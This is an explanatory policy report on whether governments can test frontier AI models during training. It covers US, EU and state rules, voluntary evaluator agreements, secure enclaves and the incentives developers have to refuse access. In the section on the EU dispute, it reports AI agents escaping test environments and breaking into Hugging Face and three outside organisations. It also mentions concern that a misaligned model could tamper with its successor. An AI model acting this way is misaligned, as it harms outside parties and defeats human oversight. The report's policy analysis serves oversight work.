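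The disagreement continued in July, when CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most capable models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

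These interventions controlled who could use a finished model. Neither the directive nor the limited release of GPT-5.6 entitled officials to a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters or a training log. Axios reported that the White House had been able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. This is evidence of access before release, but the report does not establish whether OpenAI was still training the model when officials first saw it. Chatham House criticised the approach, arguing that restricting models just before release "doesn't control or slow down the frontier of development".

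Many engineers at American AI companies are foreign nationals, so a similar export control order covering an unfinished model could stop them from working on it. This might slow or halt the training run, but it would give officials no new information about the model.

The June directive may have produced some early access as a side effect. According to ITPro, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government "expanded early access" as part of the settlement. If so, officials used a legal power over a finished model to bargain for early access to later ones. How early that access would begin is unknown.

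### Why the link to training is indirect

If UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before 1 September, as the reports indicate, then it did not test a checkpoint of that model during training either. The reversal in October does not show that UK AISI gained access during training, because a developer can share a model before release but after training has ended.

The known disputes are also a biased sample. Journalists could ask about Mythos 5.1 because it had a launch date and because Anthropic had named METR as an outside tester in the system card. When a developer declines to share a checkpoint from partway through training, there is no launch to draw attention to the refusal. The British government is unlikely to announce a refusal either, since it declines to give a running commentary on its access. The public record would look much the same whether such refusals were common or had never happened.

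Developers would also have different reasons for refusing access to a model still in training. Such a model can reveal commercial plans, and its early results can mislead, so a company might guard a checkpoint more closely than a product it is about to sell. But the White House's objection would be weaker for a half-trained model with modest hacking ability, because it would pose less of a threat to American systems. It is hard to say which of these considerations would usually matter more.

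The Mythos case still suggests that UK AISI can't count on early access. Its access to early checkpoints of Mythos 5 depended on goodwill, like the rest of its access, and less than three months after launching Mythos 5, Anthropic released its next model without any British testing.

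## What do binding rules require while a model is in training?

No law now in force in the United States or the European Union clearly entitles officials to test a model before its training ends, and the UK has no comparable law. Binding rules have gone further than the voluntary agreements by requiring developers to notify officials of training or to assess risks during it. Neither duty gives an outsider access to a checkpoint, which would require a power to inspect.

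Most of these rules apply only to models whose training uses more than a set total number of arithmetic operations.

| Rule | Training operations | Duty to notify officials during training | Duty to assess during training | Power of outsiders to inspect during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Yes, including planned training | No, but developers had to report test results | None |
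| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Yes, within two weeks | Yes under the code of practice, though lawyers dispute how far the Act covers development | Probably none for a new model |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Only certain incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Mostly left to the developer's own published plan | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Only certain incidents | Mostly left to the developer's own published plan | None |

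### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

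Companies had to report any "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected the run against intruders. They also had to report who held the model's parameters, how the company secured those parameters, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Because the duty covered planned training, officials could learn of a run before day 1 of the invented timeline. But they would not receive the model, and section 4.2 gave them no right to query a checkpoint.

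The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training compute at about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of text fragments. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion fragments. The education company DeepLearning.AI also equated the threshold with roughly a trillion parameters in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (May 2026).

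In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on activity planned for the next six months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order did not restore the reporting duty, and its section on frontier models rules out mandatory licensing.

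### Notice and assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance.

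Suppose the developer in the invented timeline uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, spread evenly over 120 days, and another 10²⁵ for post-training. It passes the EU threshold on day 15. Because it planned the run, it knows on day 1 that it will pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by day 15. The whole project uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations, too few for the American order to have required a report.

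Once a model is in this class, its developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission. The duties in Article 55 of the Act cover systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is optional, but most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The framework must name points during the model's life when the developer will run lighter tests, such as automated ones. These points can be set by date, training compute or stage of development. The developer must complete a full risk assessment before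 release.

This resembles the regular testing during training that UK AISI hoped for in 2024, except that the developer tests its own checkpoints. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, as part of the full assessment. The developer can meet this requirement with a near-final model, and the evaluators don't have to be government officials.

### Can the Commission inspect an unfinished model?

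On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on developers began to apply, the Commission gained the legal power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Neither the American nor the British institute has this power.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is not enough. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state a deadline and the fines for refusing,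 which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described this as a power to evaluate models before release. The legal provision itself covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not specify whether that model must already be on the market.

Other parts of the Act suggest that a model usually must be on the market before the power in Article 92 applies. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. Together, these provisions probably put a wholly new model on day 60 or day 150 beyond the Article 92 power.

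Two arguments support a wider reading of the Act. The duty to notify would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after their release, and the duty to assess explicitly covers risks from development. But a legislature can require notice of a future product without letting inspectors examine it early.

The position may differ when a developer is updating a model it already sells. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If Anthropic or OpenAI post-trained an old checkpoint again to make a new version, the Commission could argue that it can inspect the unfinished update because the model is already on the market. No public case seems to have tested this argument.

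Internal use is also difficult to classify. The Act treats a company's own use of an AI system in the EU as putting it into service, which can end the exemption for development. In the invented timeline, staff start using the model on day 160, while post-training continues. The Act may apply from that day if they work in Paris, but the case for applying it is much weaker if they all work in San Francisco.

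The Commission's powers over training records are clearer after a model is released. Developers must keep technical documentation on the training process, data and compute, and the Commission can demand it, but by then it is too late to affect that training.

### The dispute over escaped agents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how far the exemption reaches. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

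Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say an agent was in service because it had escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an anonymous Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

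The two sides therefore disagree about models that escape their test environment, but both accept that a model that stays inside would be beyond the Commission's authority. The official's position allows an investigation after an accident, while the voluntary agreements are meant to find problems beforehand.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that description well, because nobody planned to test the agent on Hugging Face's systems. Scannell's argument may be weaker for OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, which The Next Web reported was one of the two OpenAI models involved. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU when the test took place, it would have more difficulty claiming an exemption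 for work done before release.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing the companies' replies and could decide that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission adopts that theory and the courts accept it, the duty to assess risk would extend further into training than Scannell thinks, but the power to inspect would not automatically extend with it.

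### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives officials access to a model before training ends. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials could learn about an unreleased model this way, perhaps one still in post-training, but only through the developer's description. The RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

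### The trouble with counting operations

A compute threshold suits a duty to notify because developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts. Officials cannot measure hacking ability until there is a model to test, so a threshold based on ability cannot identify a model on the first day of training.

But compute is a poor guide to which models are most capable. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. If the 2023 order had still been in force, its general threshold would not have required Anthropic to report their training.

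backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes post-training, so the company had not left out its reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more. The threshold might therefore still catch the models that matter most to officials, but it would miss others close behind them.

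Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Such gains make any fixed threshold go out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The year after that, it would fall below the European threshold too.

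Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. At the invented rate of progress, lowering the threshold tenfold would gain about two years. As another safeguard, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold. But to do that during training, officials would have to know about the model, and its developer would have had no duty to notify them.

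Officials could also ask for a model's pre-training loss, the prediction error that falls as the model learns. Kaplan considers this loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would not reflect a jump in hacking ability during post-training, like the one between days 140 and 160 in the earlier example.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

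A proposal from Anthropic's chief executive could give outsiders much closer access than any of these laws. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for possible American legislation, including required risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators". Amodei described these evaluators in an earlier essay as having "employee-like access". Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily.

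Employees who work on a model can normally query its checkpoints, read its training logs and learn of mistakes as colleagues discover them. Evaluators with comparable access could have learned of the accidental pressure on Mythos Preview's chain of thought without waiting for Anthropic to disclose it. A law would have to define "employee-like" access, since an employee in sales sees much less than one who runs reinforcement learning. It would also have to specify whether government institutes could supply the evaluators or receive their findings.

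Anthropic's earlier framework, published in June as *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was more modest. It proposed that developers have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. This would go beyond the California and New York laws, but an evaluator could review a report without access to an unfinished model.

One objection to compulsory testing is that it invites "regulatory capture", in which leading companies secure rules that suit them and burden their competitors. DeepLearning.AI raised this objection to government-run tests in May, months before Amodei's plan. It warned that such tests would slow American developers and could help them thwart open-source rivals, and it preferred to let the market develop standard tests.

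McCandlish expected the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. But a lower threshold would also cover smaller companies, for which a team of resident evaluators would be a much greater expense. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, those evaluators also have a reason to be lenient with companies they depend on for future work. Public funding and government appointment would reduce that problem but would not remove the cost to smaller developers.

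## Could a voluntary agreement secure access during training?

A voluntary agreement can permit access during training and could make it routine. But if the developer later changes its mind, the agreement cannot secure access unless the developer would lose something by refusing.

"Voluntary" can mean that a developer is free to join an agreement, or that it is also free to leave. A company signs an ordinary contract freely but is then bound by it. The known testing agreements seem to let developers both join and leave freely.

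### Permission, routine and security

Voluntary terms can permit access during training, because developers have already given it. The clearest case involving the US institute is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. It listed both government institutes among those with early access to "these versions". This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's phrase about "various stages of model development", although OpenAI gave no dates. Developers can also choose to give much more extensive access. In 2026 researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had three weeks of deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

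Access is routine when it happens for every major model without a new negotiation. UK AISI's repeated tests of Claude checkpoints were becoming routine until Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. A voluntary agreement could replace OpenAI's default of sharing near-production models with a rule that engineers send the institute a copy of a checkpoint whenever they send one to the company's own testers. The company would then share each checkpoint unless someone had a reason to withhold it, instead of needing a reason to share it.

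Access is secure only if it continues when the developer would rather end it. A developer might want to end access because a launch is running late or because it expects a bad result, which is also when outside testing matters most. A statement of intent gives an institute little to rely on in those situations.

### The case for voluntary terms

Cooperation has deepened without a law requiring it. Anthropic said its work with the two institutes began with "initial consultations" and grew into an ongoing partnership. OpenAI gave the institutes one vaguely described version of o1 in late 2024 and several versions of o3 a few months later. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of evaluations inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed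 the agreements because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

Developers also get expertise that they would struggle to buy. Anthropic credits the institutes with deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (the study of how a particular attacker might cause harm). Government evaluators can also use classified information about real weapons or hacking groups, which few commercial testers could see. As long as the evaluators' findings help a developer improve its product, the developer has its own reason to share its models, and the lack of a penalty matters less. The findings are most useful during training, when they are easiest to act on.

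Companies and officials can also revise voluntary terms quickly. CAISI renegotiated its first agreements within two years. In late September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that promised independent audits and stronger internal controls but set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that about nine weeks later they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. A legislature could hardly have moved that fast, and a law that defined "checkpoint" badly might stay in force for years. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

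### The case against them

Only the developer knows when a training run starts and which checkpoints exist. If an agreement called for "a recent checkpoint" on day 165 of the invented timeline, the developer could send the one from day 140, saved before the jump in hacking ability, and the institute might never learn that a much stronger one existed.

Better auditing would only partly solve this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence but could still miss an undisclosed training run. They would be likely to detect a large one only at the third level, by tracking how the company uses its computing power. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered that level at best very difficult to reach.

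A developer can leave an agreement without any stated penalty, and the possibility that it might leave can influence evaluators even if it stays. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this criticism of independence rules drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, arguing that they cannot stop evaluators from softening findings in the hope of being invited back. A government institute has a similar worry, since a developer embarrassed by its report could withhold the next model. The developer has less to lose if the agreement ends, because its own staff and private firms can do much of the same testing.

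Rivals may also refuse to accept the same delay. Suppose two developers are racing to release similar models, and acting on an institute's findings takes ten days. Neither gains ground if both take the ten days, but if only one does, the other launches ten days sooner, so each has a reason not to take part unless it trusts its rival to do so. This argument is weaker for access during training than for testing just before launch, because training can continue while the institute tests a copy. The developer faces a delay only if the findings are serious enough to act on, though that is also when it is most tempted to ignore them.

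Companies can deliver less than they promise. In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI's November agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September, although they might still lead to it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, though both had publicly supported editorial independence the month before. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was also narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

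Under a voluntary agreement, a developer would usually share a checkpoint, for the reasons given in favour of such agreements. Those reasons are much weaker when the developer badly wants to refuse, so the case against relying on voluntary terms to secure access is stronger than the case for it.

### Leaks, and CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

A company can let evaluators test a model over an API without handing over the parameters, but even the model's replies can help a rival imitate it. Training methods are harder to protect because evaluators who work inside a company see how it builds its models.

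According to Reuters, companies and evaluators have discussed ways to prevent such leaks, including having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that can see confidential material but stays out of decisions where that material could give someone an unfair advantage. Such rules are familiar in other industries, but evaluators may be less frank with a company observer in the room, and some information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

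The institutes also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions. If a developer records the questions, it could train later checkpoints on them, even by accident, and the scores would then be a poor measure of the model's ability. This danger is greatest when the tested model is still in training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could avoid retaining evaluators' data on request, but that this was not always technically possible for new models before release. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of proprietary systems, argues that effective testing requires privacy for both sides.

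CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for secure computation across organisations, plan to study technical ways to evaluate an AI system when the model, the data or the tests must remain confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) of 27 March describes their research and development agreement.

One way to do this is with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The steps are roughly these:

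1. The developer and the institute agree on a program that will run the tests and on what it may reveal.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of it.
3. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they approved.
4. The developer sends an encrypted checkpoint, and the institute sends encrypted test questions.
5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tests and releases only the agreed results, such as a score for each subject.

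The institute can test the model without holding its parameters or showing the developer the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tried its PySyft software with Anthropic and UK AISI, using enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in production. A full test would be much harder to set up, because a frontier model needs many chips working together and tests of agents also need tools and simulated computers.

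Secrecy also makes it harder to diagnose failures. Evaluators of the early version of o1 had to examine its mistakes to learn that some were only formatting errors. If only a score leaves the enclave, nobody can find and correct for such errors, so the agreed results would have to include some examples of failures.

An enclave also cannot show that the developer supplied its latest checkpoint. The training system could record a fingerprint of each saved checkpoint in a list. The institute could later confirm that the version it tested was on the list, but it would have to trust that the list was complete.

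The agreement with OpenMined is for research and does not give CAISI access to any developer's model. NIST says the methods might measure, for example, how AI affects workers' productivity. Applying the methods to unfinished frontier models would require further work and a willing developer.

### Limited staff, time and money

Testing several checkpoints of every model could quickly exhaust an institute's budget. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. At those prices, the US centre's entire $10 million allocation would pay for 16 to 33 basic audits, enough to test three checkpoints each of 5 to 11 models a year. A government laboratory's costs may differ from a private auditor's, but the budget would not cover a full examination of every checkpoint.

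An institute could run the same automated tests on each checkpoint and have experts investigate only when a score jumps, much as UK AISI's tiered testing already works. It would need enough time for both the automated tests and the expert work. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 before release was between two and three weeks. That is enough for UK AISI's automated tests and perhaps its standard manual work, but not for its longest studies. Starting during post-training would give evaluators more time without delaying the launch.

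An institute may also be able to make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this idea by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's internal activity it could access, then measured its performance on three tasks.

More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access mattered most for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, seeing one layer of each model's internal activity was crucial, but seeing more layers added little. Deeper access sometimes did not help at all with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

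These results suggest that a developer unwilling to share its parameters might offer more queries instead, at least for some tests. But extra queries would be a poor substitute for parameters if the institute wants to check whether the developer is being honest about its answers. The exact trade-offs may not carry over, because the first two tasks used small classifiers, none of the tasks measured hacking ability, and the experiment did not compare checkpoints from different stages of training.

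The developer's engineers must also prepare each checkpoint and answer questions, and running a copy uses computing power that could go to training. The government could pay for the computing, and a fixed schedule of three or four checkpoints would make the work easier to plan. If all the leading developers accepted the same schedule, none would fall behind the others by taking part. Smaller companies would probably need a lighter version or public support.

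### Checkpoints that cannot yet follow instructions

A checkpoint from day 60 of the invented timeline may have learned a good deal of chemistry but respond to a chemistry question by writing more questions. Evaluators can still test it by measuring probabilities instead of reading replies. They pair the question with each of four possible answers and record the probability the model assigns to the words of each answer. The model is marked correct if it assigns the highest probability to the right answer. Guessing would score 25%, so a checkpoint that scores 70% has learned something about the subject even if it cannot hold a conversation.

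To compare how probable a model finds different answers, evaluators need token probabilities, which Anthropic has already provided to UK AISI for Mythos 5. Evaluators usually also adjust for length, since a long answer is less probable than a short one simply because it contains more words.

An institute could also give every checkpoint the same short course of fine-tuning before testing it. A few thousand question-and-answer examples can teach a model the expected format without adding much knowledge, so differences between checkpoints would mostly reflect the main training. The developer could do the fine-tuning itself or let the institute do it over an API. Neither method would show how well the model could carry out a long hacking task. Tests of that ability are better left until day 150 or later. Even then, evaluators should treat a low score as a minimum, as the problems with o1 showed.

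### Terms an agreement would need

An agreement would first need to specify when the developer must tell the institute about a model that is still in training. Notice at the start of a planned run above a certain size would give the earliest warning. But much of a model's practical skill may come from post-training, so the institute should also be told when a checkpoint beats the developer's best released model on agreed tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose reviews prompted by events such as training runs, post-training and serious incidents.

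The agreement would also need a schedule of checkpoints. It might require one at the end of pre-training, one halfway through post-training and one before wide internal use, with a minimum number of days to test each. The checkpoint before internal use would address the danger, described in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that a misaligned model working inside the company might tamper with its successor. According to Apollo Research, the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

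An agreement also needs to define "access". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) separates access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed for testing. It proposes three levels, from querying a model with minimal information about it to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information. It also notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. An agreement could be more specific by stating a level for each checkpoint, perhaps simple queries on day 60 and a helpful-only version with token probabilities on day 150.

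Confidentiality terms should protect the model and the tests without hiding the agreement itself. In sample contract clauses that OpenAI published in 2025, the confidential information includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An assessor bound by that clause could not tell the public what access the company had promised, so outsiders could not check whether the company had provided it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for transparency about the nature of evaluators' access and the broader terms of their work.

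The institute would need the right to report a refusal. A short, standard statement would be enough, giving the date of the request and the kind of checkpoint the developer did not supply. If the model's existence is still secret, the institute could tell a legislative committee in private and publish the statement after the release. In its letter, the forum also asks for protection against retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). For a government institute, that could mean barring developers from cancelling later tests because of an unwelcome report.

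Finally, the agreement would need a consequence for refusing access, such as a payment or the loss of a government contract. The table compares these terms with the public descriptions of the American arrangements.

| Term | 2024 memoranda | May 2026 agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for notice | Announcement covers "major new models"; any trigger is not public | Not public | Developers may ask whether a model under development is covered; no duty to notify |
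| Schedule of checkpoints | Access before and after release; any schedule is not public | Evaluation before public availability; any schedule is not public | No schedule; up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners |
| Form of access | Not public | Agreements support classified testing; detailed terms are not public | Not specified in the order; framework text is not public |
| Confidentiality | Not public | Not public | Press reports describe secure environments and access logs; framework text is not public |
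| Right to report a refusal | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Consequence for refusing | Not public; none in the announcement | Not public; none in the announcement | None known, as participation is voluntary |

The 2024 memoranda could contain a detailed but unpublished schedule, and the renegotiated agreements could contain a better one. But a consequence that customers and legislators don't know about can put only private pressure on a developer.

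### Between a promise and a statute

Governments have ways to make refusal costly without passing a law that requires access. A developer has a financial reason to refuse if

*C* > *B* + *p* × *L*,

where *C* is the cost of sharing a checkpoint, *B* is the value of the institute's findings to the developer, *L* is what the developer would lose by refusing and *p* is the chance that it would actually suffer that loss.

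Suppose that sharing costs the developer $5 million, the findings are worth $2 million to it, and a refusal could lose it $20 million in business. If the chance of losing that business, *p*, is 10%, the expected benefit of sharing is $4 million, so the developer does better by refusing. If *p* is 50%, the expected benefit is $12 million, and the developer does better by sharing. During training, *p* is probably close to zero because outsiders rarely learn of a refusal.

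An enforceable contract would raise both *p* and *L*. The government could offer secure test facilities or threat briefings in return for checkpoints delivered on a schedule. The contract could set a payment for each missed checkpoint or let a court order the developer to supply the checkpoint. Lawyers would struggle to set a fair payment for a missed test, and a developer might not sign unless its rivals did too. The contract could still use an existing legal form, since CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is of a kind that federal laboratories already use for joint research with outside organisations.

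A government can use its power as a customer by setting procurement conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a requirement for government purchases, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence. A government could also require a company to share checkpoints on schedule before selling the resulting model to public bodies. This would have little effect on a company that sells mostly to private customers, and officials might waive the condition if the government needed the model more than the company needed the sale.

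Someone would also have to decide whether the company had met the condition. Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking outside validation. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money. These centres could also check whether a developer had kept to a schedule of checkpoints, and officials with security clearances could make the final decision.

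Publicly reporting refusals would take fewer resources than the other measures. It raises *p* because customers, investors and insurers learn of the refusal. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as in other kinds of auditing. An institute could state that it had been unable to assess a model's hacking ability during training, so that readers would not mistake the gap in its report for a good result. UK AISI would need an exception to the government's policy against a "running commentary" to do this.

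The White House accord relies mostly on reputation for now. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that officials announced no way to enforce it. The promised external auditors could examine training, but the published deadlines do not require this or set a date for the auditors to finish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators inside a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on its decisions.

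Even so, a public promise can have legal effects that a private one lacks. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, urges companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A developer that publicly promised a checkpoint halfway through post-training and then withheld it might have to explain why to any of them. It might also face a claim that it had misled customers or investors, though a court would need to find more than a broken promise. While the terms stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether the developer kept to them.
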